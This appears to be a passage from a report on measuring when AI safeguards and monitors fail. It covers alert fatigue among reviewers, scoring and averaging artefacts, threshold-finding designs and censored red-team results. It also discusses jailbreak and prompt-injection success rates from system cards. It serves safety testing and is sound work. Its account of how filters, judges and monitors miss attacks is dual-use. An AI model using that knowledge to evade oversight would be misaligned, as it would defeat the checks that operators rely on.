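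Most of an AI monitor's alarms can easily be false, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it raises 9 true alarms and 500 false ones, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

The shape of the decline may depend on its cause. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload, caused by the amount and complexity of current work, from desensitisation, caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Overload should ease when the number of alerts falls, while desensitisation may last. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance of alerts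 falls by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If each additional alert cuts the previous acceptance rate by 30%, five would reduce acceptance to about a sixth of its original level.

Human reviewers under pressure can also shorten each review, as nurses do when they skip standard steps. The queueing formula leaves this out, because it uses the same review time at 99 arrivals an hour as at 50. When reviewers rush, the queue stays short while the error rate rises, so an operator who tracks only the waiting time won't notice. To measure the effect, an operator can add known dangerous cases to the reviewers' ordinary work, as Anthropic did, and compare how many they catch at different alarm rates.

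## When the metric creates or hides a sudden drop

A degradation curve can show a cliff edge when the safeguard declined gradually, or a gentle slope when several safeguards collapsed. These errors come from how testers score each trial, average the scores and draw the graph. The best-known dispute about them concerns AI abilities, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards.

### All-or-nothing scores

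In 2022, researchers reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they got larger, and called these abilities "emergent". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, smaller versions of GPT-3 failed at three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters could do it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps came from scoring that gave no credit for partly correct answers.

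If an answer has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. For 20 steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 80% | 1.2% |

When per-step reliability falls by 9 percentage points, from 99% to 90%, full success falls by 70 points.

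Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump in accuracy between smaller and larger models became a steady improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smaller models got some answers completely right. A small test can easily miss these successes, since a model that solves 1.2% of problems has a 56% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50. In BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

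The same effect can make a safeguard seem to collapse. Suppose an AI agent needs 20 steps to complete a harmful task and may refuse at any of them. As an attack gets stronger, the refusal rate per step falls from 20% to 10% to 1%. The share of tasks the agent completes rises from 1% to 12% to 82%, so the safeguard will seem to fail suddenly to a tester who measures only task completion.

A pass mark has a similar effect. In FAR.AI's leaderboard, an attack that succeeded on 54 of 72 requests counted as universal, but one that succeeded on 53 did not. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail score jumps when the underlying quantity crosses the pass mark, no matter how gradually that quantity changes.

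### When the all-or-nothing result matters

Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of 137 emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want a perfect answer. He gives the example of 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but both are wrong, and any partial credit would be arbitrary.

This reply is also persuasive for safeguards. An attacker who needs a working program may gain little from one with a step missing, so task completion can be the best measure of harm. The operator then faces a real cliff, even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model. The per-step score is still useful as a warning, because when compliance per step rises from 70% to 80%, the task completion rate rises only from 0.08% to 1.2%, which most tests would not detect.

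Predicting one score from the other is harder, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict all-or-nothing ones. The formula p^L assumes independent steps, but an agent that has complied with one harmful step may be more likely to comply with the next. With 90% compliance per step on a 20-step task, the completion rate is 12% if the steps are independent, but 90% if the agent complies with every step in 90% of runs and refuses every step in the rest. Testers therefore need to measure both scores.

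Some jumps remain even when the scoring is continuous. Wei points to a phonetic transcription task in which the model's average prediction error also changed abruptly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed, using the largest error on any single token as a continuous score, and the models still fell into separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training, which a single badly chosen metric could not explain.

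Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all jumps were illusions. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all. These studies concern what models learn, so they don't show how often safeguards have real cliffs.

### Averages over different thresholds

Averaging can produce the opposite error. Suppose each of n filters catches everything up to its own threshold Tᵢ and misses everything from there on. At stress x, the average miss rate is the share of filters whose thresholds are at or below x:

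average miss rate = (number of filters with Tᵢ ≤ x)/n = F(x)

F is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Its slope depends only on how the thresholds are spread out, so the average can look smooth even though every individual curve is a vertical step.

For example, the thresholds might be normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 16,000 words and a standard deviation of two doublings. The average miss rate would then be 16% at 4,000 words, 31% at 8,000, 50% at 16,000 and 69% at 32,000. It rises by 0.8 logits per doubling, compared with 1.1 for the gradual filter.

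Real curves are rarely vertical. If each filter's own curve is a cumulative normal with spread s, and the thresholds have spread t, the average has a spread of

√(s² + t²)

This holds because a filter misses an input when its threshold plus a random fluctuation is below x, and the variances of two independent quantities add. With s = 0.3 doublings and t = 2, the average has a spread of 2.02, compared with 2.00 if every filter were perfectly abrupt. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the average about how suddenly each filter fails.

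Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found this pattern in language model training. For most tokens they tracked, the model's error stayed level, dropped quickly and levelled off again. The average error across tokens declined smoothly, and the shape of its curve depended mainly on when the model learned each token. *EdgeBench* (2026) offers a similar explanation of how many jagged task scores average into one smooth curve. Xu found a smooth average across seven monitor models, even though two of them collapsed.

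The average curve matters when the thresholds belong to different requests, because one operator receives all those requests and the total number of failures rises gradually. If the thresholds belong to different filters, an operator who uses only one filter faces a sudden collapse, so the individual curve matters.

Quantiles help in the second case. In the example, the median filter misses nothing below 16,000 words and everything above that length. At about 2,700 words, one filter in ten already misses everything, but the average miss rate is only 10%.

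Testers should also plot the failure rate for the worst group of requests, such as those in one language or on one subject. If a group makes up a tenth of all requests and its protection collapses completely, the overall failure rate rises by at most 10 percentage points. But a small group can have a high failure rate by chance. If 20 groups of 20 requests all have a true failure rate of 10%, the worst group will typically show about 25%.

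Psychologists have dealt with the same problem in studies of learning. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 people who each discovered a rule suddenly but at different times, so the group's average rose gradually. They lined up the individual curves at the moment each person reached a set level of accuracy, which made the jump visible. In experiments with real people, accuracy rose by about 40 points from one block of six trials to the next.

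Aligning curves at a chosen moment can exaggerate a jump, because that moment may be the start of a lucky streak. Smith and Ell checked for this with a second simulation and found almost no exaggeration at the accuracy levels people had shown. Testers who align safeguard curves at their failure thresholds need a similar check.

Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, add that averaging over time can hide a jump within one animal. A tester who puts all inputs between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens into one group could miss a cliff in the same way.

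Plotting a failure curve for an individual request requires repeated trials at each stress level. With only one trial per level, the measured failure rate is either 0% or 100%, so the curve jumps between them even if the true chance of failure rises slowly. Twenty trials per level can distinguish a request that fails half the time from one that always fails.

### The choice of axis

A curve can also look like a cliff because of how the tester draws it. Imagine a filter whose miss rate rises by exactly one percentage point for every 1,000 tokens of input:

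| Input length (tokens) | Miss rate | Rise since the previous row (points) | Rise since the previous row (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | – | – |
| 2,000 | 2% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 8,000 | 8% | 4 | 0.7 |
| 16,000 | 16% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 32,000 | 32% | 16 | 0.9 |
| 64,000 | 64% | 32 | 1.3 |

This is a straight line when length is on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of length the same width, the curve stays low and then rises steeply. If the vertical axis is also changed to logits, the curve is nearly straight at first and bends upwards only slightly.

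The logit axis also makes small failure rates visible. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% covers the same distance, 2.3 logits, as a rise from 50% to 91%. On an ordinary percentage axis the first change is invisible, although it means 1,000 harmful answers per million requests instead of 100. Logit and logarithmic axes can't show zero. A graph of fine-tuning attacks with a logarithmic horizontal axis therefore has no place for the original model, which sits at zero, and would leave out the steep early rise that Peng and colleagues measured.

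Critics of emergent abilities objected that the logarithmic axis created the jumps. Wei replied that one of the jumps was still visible on a linear axis, and that a logarithmic axis is natural because developers increase model size by multiples. For safeguards, the axis should likewise match how the stress grows in practice. A logarithmic axis suits the number of scripted attempts, which can easily grow tenfold, while a linear axis suits the length of a conversation, which grows one turn at a time.

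Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis can turn any rising curve into a straight line or a step. A claim that a filter "collapses on long inputs" is therefore incomplete without figures, such as a miss rate that rose from 1% to 60% when input length doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 words. If the levels of stress can only be ranked, as with a set of unfamiliar datasets, testers can report a large difference between neighbouring levels but can't say that a small change in stress caused it.

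### When the judge's errors change

Most large safety tests rely on an automated judge. If p is the true failure rate, the judge reports

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

where s is the share of harmful answers it flags and f is the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. With constant s and f, the measured curve is a compressed version of the true one. Larger distortions occur when the judge's accuracy changes with the stress.

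| True failure rate | s | f | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 90% | 30% | 31% |
| 60% | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |

In the second row, a stronger attack has garbled the answers and the judge flags many harmless ones, so the tester sees a cliff that doesn't exist. In the third row, the safeguard has collapsed, but the judge misses most of the harm, so the measured rate barely moves.

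*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varies with the attack, the model and the subject. People labelled 6,642 answers from four open models under five attacks. Four established judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

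These figures overstate how badly judges perform in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Most of the flagged answers were still harmless. The paper reports 5,205 harmless answers and 1,437 harmful ones, although it swaps their percentages.

The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. But precision depends on the true failure rate as well as on the judge. If a judge flags 90% of harmful answers (s) and 1% of harmless ones (f), its precision is 99% when the true failure rate is 60%, but 31% when the true rate is 0.5%. One precision figure therefore can't correct a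 whole degradation curve, so human reviewers need to check a sample of answers at every stress level, including answers the judge didn't flag.

### When the test format changes

The form of a question can also shift the result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in two forms, multiple-choice and open-ended. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers:

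| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, changing the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the differences include the effect of the different scoring methods. Gringras does not interpret them as changes in the models' underlying safety.

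A format change partway along a curve can therefore look like a cliff, and Gringras's main experiment probably includes an example. Gringras tested six models alone and in three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time with no scaffold, 75.1% and 75.0% with two of the scaffolds, and 68.6% with the most complex one. Gringras describes this decline as more like a threshold than a gradual slope.

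The most complex scaffold split each question among several copies of the model, and most of those copies never saw the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. The missing options probably caused much of the drop, although the restored version also changed the instructions.

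Pooling the models also hid large effects. On the sycophancy test, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the overall score rose by only 0.4 points.

Other choices of format also affect results. *SameFact* (2026) presented the same safety facts to models in different ways. Models' judgements about a situation correlated strongly with their decisions at a safety checkpoint (0.82), but only moderately with their first action in an open task (0.47). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the rates measure different things. The same objection applies to two points on one curve if the tester changed the judge, the format or the definition of success between them.

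### Checks before calling a drop a cliff

A tester who finds a sudden drop should first rescore the same answers with a second metric. If the first metric required 20 successful steps, the second could count the steps completed. A drop that appears only under the first metric may still matter to the operator, but it is not evidence that the model's behaviour changed abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this check for sudden gains in ability, along with separating easy and hard cases and varying the prompts.

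Testing at more closely spaced stress levels shows how abrupt the drop is. For example, WildGuard's slope of 1.5 logits per doubling between 1,024 and 4,096 words is an average over two doublings. If the whole rise happened within half a doubling, the slope there was about 6 logits per doubling, steeper than the steep filter's. Tests at roughly 1,450, 2,050 and 2,900 words would help show whether the rise was even or sudden.

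Plotting a separate curve for each model and group of requests can show whether they all failed together or only some did. It also helps catch jumps caused by a change in the mix of requests. If the longest inputs in a test happen to contain the hardest requests, the average failure rate can jump at that length even though no group's failure rate changed.

The last check is to repeat the test around the drop with new prompts, because the largest jump on a curve is partly due to chance. If the true failure rate is 30% at all ten stress levels and each level is tested with 100 different prompts, the largest rise between neighbouring levels will typically be about 10 percentage points. Reusing the same prompts can also reproduce a pattern specific to that set. Biroli, for example, traced a misleading exponential fall in unbroken requests to the hardest request in a limited set. The tester should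 fix the judge, format and stress levels before running the new prompts, and count the cliff as confirmed only if the drop appears again between the same two levels.

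## Locating a threshold with few tests

Closely spaced stress levels and repeat runs are practical if a script makes the attempts and a program judges the answers, but much less so if a specialist spends a day on each test. A tester who can run only 40 tests has to choose the stress levels carefully, and may still be unable to tell a cliff edge from a steep slope.

### Choosing the stress levels

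A hypothetical filter has a miss rate that follows a logistic curve, rising by 1.39 logits with each doubling of input length. It misses 1% of attacks at about 1,600 words, 20% at 8,000, 50% at 16,000 and 80% at 32,000. The tester doesn't know any of this, and each test shows only whether the filter caught or missed one attack.

With a fixed grid, the tester chooses the levels in advance and divides the tests equally among them. Forty tests over eight levels gives five per level, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, calculates that estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 tests at a single level, unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. A grid also uses many tests at levels far from the threshold.

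With bisection, the tester tries the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half seems to contain the threshold, and so on. Six tests can narrow 64 possible positions to one. This works well if the same stress always gives the same result, as with a fixed limit on how many tokens a monitor can read. When results are partly random, one unlucky test can permanently rule out the correct half. For example, if the range is 1,000 to 64,000 words, the first test is at 8,000, the middle on a log scale. If the filter misses the attack there, which happens 20% of the time, the search never goes above 8,000 words, although the 50% threshold is at 16,000.

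The up-and-down method, which the statisticians Dixon and Mood published in 1948, can recover from an unlucky result. The tester raises the stress by one step each time the filter catches an attack and lowers it by one step each time the filter misses. Here is a short run with steps of one doubling:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
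| Thousands of words | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Caught or missed | C | C | M | C | C | M | M | C | M | M | C | C |

One way to estimate the 50% threshold is to average the peaks and valleys, as lecture slides by Tan and Pizlo describe. Here the peaks and valleys are 16, 8, 32, 8, 16 and 4 thousand words. Their average on a logarithmic scale is about 11,300 words, half a doubling below the true value.

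Nine of the twelve tests were at 8,000 or 16,000 words, close to the threshold, which makes the method efficient. According to *Staircase bioassay* (1991), it can estimate a 50% point with as few as one-fifth of the subjects that a fixed grid needs for the same precision.

Twelve tests are usually too few, though. *An Adequate Infusion Rate of Remimazolam for Induction of General Anesthesia* used the method to find a dose and planned for 44 patients, because the method typically needs about 40. The first level should also be near the middle of the curve. For the step size, *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (Broniatowski and Miranda, 2020) gives a range of half to twice the standard deviation of the thresholds, which is about 0.7 to 2.6 doublings for the example filter.

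### Why the 1% point is harder to find

The up-and-down run never went below 4,000 words, so it contains no tests near the 1% threshold. The tester has to extrapolate from the fitted curve, which puts the 1% threshold 4.6/k doublings below the 50% threshold. If the tester overestimates the slope k by a factor of two, the estimated 1% threshold is about 5,100 words instead of 1,600, even if the 50% threshold is right.

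Testing elsewhere on the curve would help, but the 1% point is hard to locate with any design. Oron gives a benchmark for an ideal experiment, in which the tester could see the exact stress at which each attack starts to succeed. With n tests, the variance of the estimated threshold for failure rate p is roughly

p(1 − p)/(n · f²)

where f is the steepness of the failure curve at that threshold. For a logistic curve, f is k · p(1 − p), so the variance is

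1/(n · k² · p(1 − p))

This is 4/(nk²) at the 50% point and about 101/(nk²) at the 1% point. Locating the 1% point as precisely as the 50% point would therefore take about 25 times as many tests. Real tests give only a pass or a fail, so they provide less information.

Broniatowski and Miranda simulated 1,000 up-and-down experiments, each with 100 tests of a material whose strength had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The estimated mean was only about 6% too low on average, but the estimated standard deviation was about two and a half times the true value. The true stress that breaks 1 specimen in 1,000 was about 29, but the average estimate was about −22, which is physically impossible.

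Some designs target a lower failure rate directly. In the biased coin design, the tester lowers the stress after every failure but raises it after a success only with probability p/(1 − p), where p is the target failure rate. That probability is one in nine for a 10% target and one in 99 for a 1% target, so at 1% the tester could use most of a 40-test budget without ever raising the stress.

Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, simulated this design for explosives. After 30 tests, its estimates of the 10% to 90% thresholds were more accurate than those from the ordinary up-and-down method, but its errors were still mostly larger away from the middle of that range. Its confidence intervals were also unreliable with so few tests.

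Christensen and Novik warn against a simpler rule from the United Nations' manual on explosives, which lowers the stress until six tests in a row produce no explosion. When they applied it to the same explosive at two spacings of friction levels, the wide spacing gave a limit of 80 newtons, which classifies the material as insensitive, and the close spacing gave 48, which classifies it as sensitive. Judging a filter by whether it catches six attacks in a row has the same weakness, because a filter that misses 10% of attacks would pass 53% of the time.

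### Comparing a step with a slope

Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks at 4,000 words and 20 at 16,000, and a filter misses 1 of the shorter attacks and 18 of the longer ones. A logistic curve with a slope of 2.6 logits per doubling of length fits these results exactly, but so does a step model in which the miss rate is 5% up to some length and 90% beyond it. The tester should report that they cannot tell whether the filter degrades gradually or abruptly, because the two lengths are too far apart.

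A third level, at 8,000 words, may settle the question. The logistic curve predicts about 8 misses in 20 there, while the step model predicts either 1 or 18. To compare the models, the tester finds the version of each that makes the counts most likely. The log-likelihood of the counts is the sum over all levels of

m · ln p + (n − m) · ln(1 − p)

where n is the number of tests at a level, m the number of misses, and p the miss rate that the model predicts. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit better by chance, so the tester can use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each one:

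AIC = 2 · (adjustable numbers) − 2 · (log-likelihood)

A lower AIC is better. The logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, and the step model has three: the two miss rates and the position of the step.

| Missed at 8,000 words | AIC, logistic | AIC, step | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 51.9 | 61.7 | A slope fits much better |
| 2 of 20 | 41.3 | 40.3 | Cannot tell |
| 1 of 20 | 38.0 | 34.9 | A step fits somewhat better |

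As a rule of thumb, a difference below 2 means little and one of about 10 is strong evidence. In the second row, the tester should next try about 11,300 words, halfway between 8,000 and 16,000 on a logarithmic scale. The logistic fit predicts a miss rate of 54% there, while the step model predicts either about 8% or about 90%.

Even in the last row, the evidence favours a step only over a simple logistic curve, so the miss rate could still climb smoothly but very steeply between 8,000 and 16,000 words. The tester can report a large rise within one doubling in word count, which may be all an operator needs to know.

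### Experts who run out of time

Tests with a time limit often give censored results. Suppose ten experts each have 40 hours to break a filter. Four succeed, after 6, 11, 19 and 30 hours. One leaves after 15 hours, and the other five are still trying when the time runs out. The four who succeeded took 16.5 hours on average, but this badly understates the filter's strength because it ignores the six who didn't break it.

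A survival curve uses all ten results. It shows the share of experts who have not yet broken the filter, calculated with the Kaplan–Meier method described earlier for long conversations:

| Hours | What happens | Experts still trying just before | Share yet to break the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One succeeds | 10 | 90% |
| 11 | One succeeds | 9 | 80% |
| 15 | One leaves | 8 | 80% |
| 19 | One succeeds | 7 | 69% |
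| 30 | One succeeds | 6 | 57% |
| 40 | Time runs out | 5 | 57% |

The curve never falls to 50%, so the median time is more than 40 hours. A specific estimate would require an assumption about what happens after that. If the chance of success per hour were constant, the ten experts' 281 hours of work and four successes would imply a median of about 49 hours. But the experts may become more likely to succeed as they learn, which would make the true median shorter.

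The method also assumes that the expert who left was as likely to succeed as those who stayed. If people leave because they are making no progress, the curve makes the filter look weaker than it is.

Limits on computation can censor results in the same way. The AI Security Institute found that an AI agent's measured abilities change when testers raise the cap on its computation. A safeguard that withstands an attacking agent under a low cap may therefore fail under a higher one.

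### No failures in 300 trials

If a safeguard never fails in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the rule of three. It comes from asking which failure rate p would produce no failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, 10 million similar requests would produce 100,000 failures. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

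Independence is a strong requirement. If the 300 trials are 30 harmful requests with ten similar wordings each, and the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10%.

Adaptive attackers violate the independence assumption more completely, because their later trials depend on earlier ones. Suppose one attack method in 1,000 defeats a filter. A test of 300 randomly chosen methods has a 74% chance of finding none that works, but an attacker who keeps searching will eventually find one and can then reuse it.

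The tester can instead treat each attacker as one trial. If ten experts all fail to break a filter in 40 hours, up to 26% of similar experts might still succeed in that time. Counting each of the thousands of messages they sent as a trial would give a lower but more misleading figure.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer with access to a model's output probabilities can learn from a test even if it produces no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each query would produce a particular harmful answer. These probabilities can be far too small to measure by sampling answers. The researchers then used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

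Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by about the same factor. Suppose that factor is one half:

| Queries | Harmful-answer probability of the worst query | −log₁₀ of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
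| 10,000 | 1% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 |

In this invented case, a test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures, yet the trend suggests that 100,000 queries would include one that works one time in ten. This method extrapolates to more queries, whereas SABER, described earlier, extrapolates to more attempts at the same requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes and models, that share fell to 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method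 that fitted a log-normal-type curve to all the queries.

A more realistic experiment measured how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's sampled answers contained key information about a substance. Forecasts of the worst query's success rate were off by 17 percentage points on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether that rate would exceed 50%.

A fit to ten queries depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. It also can't predict a cliff caused by a kind of query the test didn't include. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. They checked forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular service may receive billions of queries.

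### Deciding when to stop testing

Some stress levels need far fewer tests than others. If a filter misses 19 of the first 20 attacks at one length, another 180 tests there will add little. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that stops testing where the result is already clear, so testers can run the remaining tests where the result is still uncertain.

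After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that by default has a 97% probability of containing the true score. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a width the tester chose, such as 5 percentage points, or when more data barely narrows it. The tool applies these rules to repeated trials of one question and to groups of questions, so a tester could make each stress level a separate group.

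Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For pass-or-fail results, the most common kind in safeguard tests, it would have saved 59% to 84%.

Rare failures need more care because a short run without failures quickly gives a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a 5-point target and no failures, a simple calculation suggests that optstop would stop after about 350 trials instead of about 70. None of the scores in the nine main tests was low enough to trigger this rule, but Pilditch tested it separately.

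The rule adds trials only for low scores. If a tester scores each refusal as a success, a safeguard that refuses 99.5% of harmful requests has a high score and gets no extra trials, so the tester should score successful attacks instead. A safeguard with a 2% failure rate also gets no extra trials, although a 5-point interval is much too wide to locate a 1% threshold.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. The method assumes that trials within a group are interchangeable and come in random order, so it isn't suitable for an attacker who learns from each attempt. AISI's *Early Stopping* explains how testers can write other rules in the same software, such as one that concentrates on cases near the limit of a model's ability.

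### METR's time horizon

The best-known threshold in AI testing measures ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, derives it from the logistic curves of success against task length described earlier. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent's curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

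h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The difference is a factor of 5.5, so someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can rely on it only for much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't report this figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. Similarly, a judge's false flags in safeguard tests can keep the measured failure rate above 1% even for a perfect safeguard.

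A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a single task of that length can be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A fitted curve can hide a sudden drop. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. The logistic curve smoothed over this drop and put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes. But with so few tasks of these lengths, the drop could be partly due to chance.

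Failures on easy tasks can also distort the curve, because they are extremely unlikely under a steep logistic curve, so fitting them flattens the slope. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few chance misses on short inputs could make a filter's cliff look like a gentle slope in the same way.

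Censoring also affects the human times, because METR averages only the successful human attempts at each task. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, its horizon is beyond the range of the test. METR therefore considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and in November 2026 it added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

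METR compared different curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. With about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. A tester with little data could use a slope estimated from similar safeguards to get a steadier estimate of the threshold, but that slope would be no evidence of whether the safeguard being tested has a cliff edge.

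## Reporting a failure threshold

METR publishes both its time horizons and the curve behind them. Reports on safeguards seldom include such a curve, and most use one of the four formats below. Three of the examples come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The 7-hour result, described earlier, comes from the UK AI Security Institute.

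| Format | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One rate | Harmless responses to 94.67% of single harmful requests | Repeated attempts and long conversations |
| Rates at several budgets | Attack success of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Larger budgets |
| Expert hours | 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak | How much experts differ |
| No universal jailbreak found | None in about 74 hours | Narrower failures, and how long success would take |

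### What the four formats hide

Anthropic gives the 94.67% with a margin of 0.73 percentage points. That margin covers random variation in the choice of prompts, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of results under harder conditions. On suicide and self-harm, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations, with a margin of 14 percentage points. Anthropic graded the two tests differently, so the results aren't two points on one curve. Both tests also left out the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. With the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, the 60% rose to 94%.

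Success rates at several attempt budgets can contain little more information than a single rate. Fable 5.1's rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for 1, 10 and 15 attempts come from one of Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, in which 5 of 7,124 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. The rates for 10 and 15 attempts are almost exactly 10 and 15 times that figure. Five successes are too few to show how the curve would bend at 100 or 1,000 attempts. Gray Swan also took the attacks from public competitions that targeted other models, and Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse against attacks written for them. Fable 5.1's rate may therefore be low partly because the model is new.

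Another test in the same system card gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without probes to detect prompt injection, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 31 scenarios at least once. With the probes, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 18 scenarios. The probes therefore cut successful attacks by 78% and the number of vulnerable scenarios by 42%. A developer could truthfully report either reduction alone, but reporting both measures, as Anthropic does, is better.

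"No universal jailbreak found" is a censored result, meaning that testing ended before a jailbreak was found. If testers had a constant chance of success per hour, 74 hours without success would give 95% confidence only that the median time to a jailbreak is above about 17 hours. The 74-hour total could also describe either one person working for two weeks or ten people working for a day.

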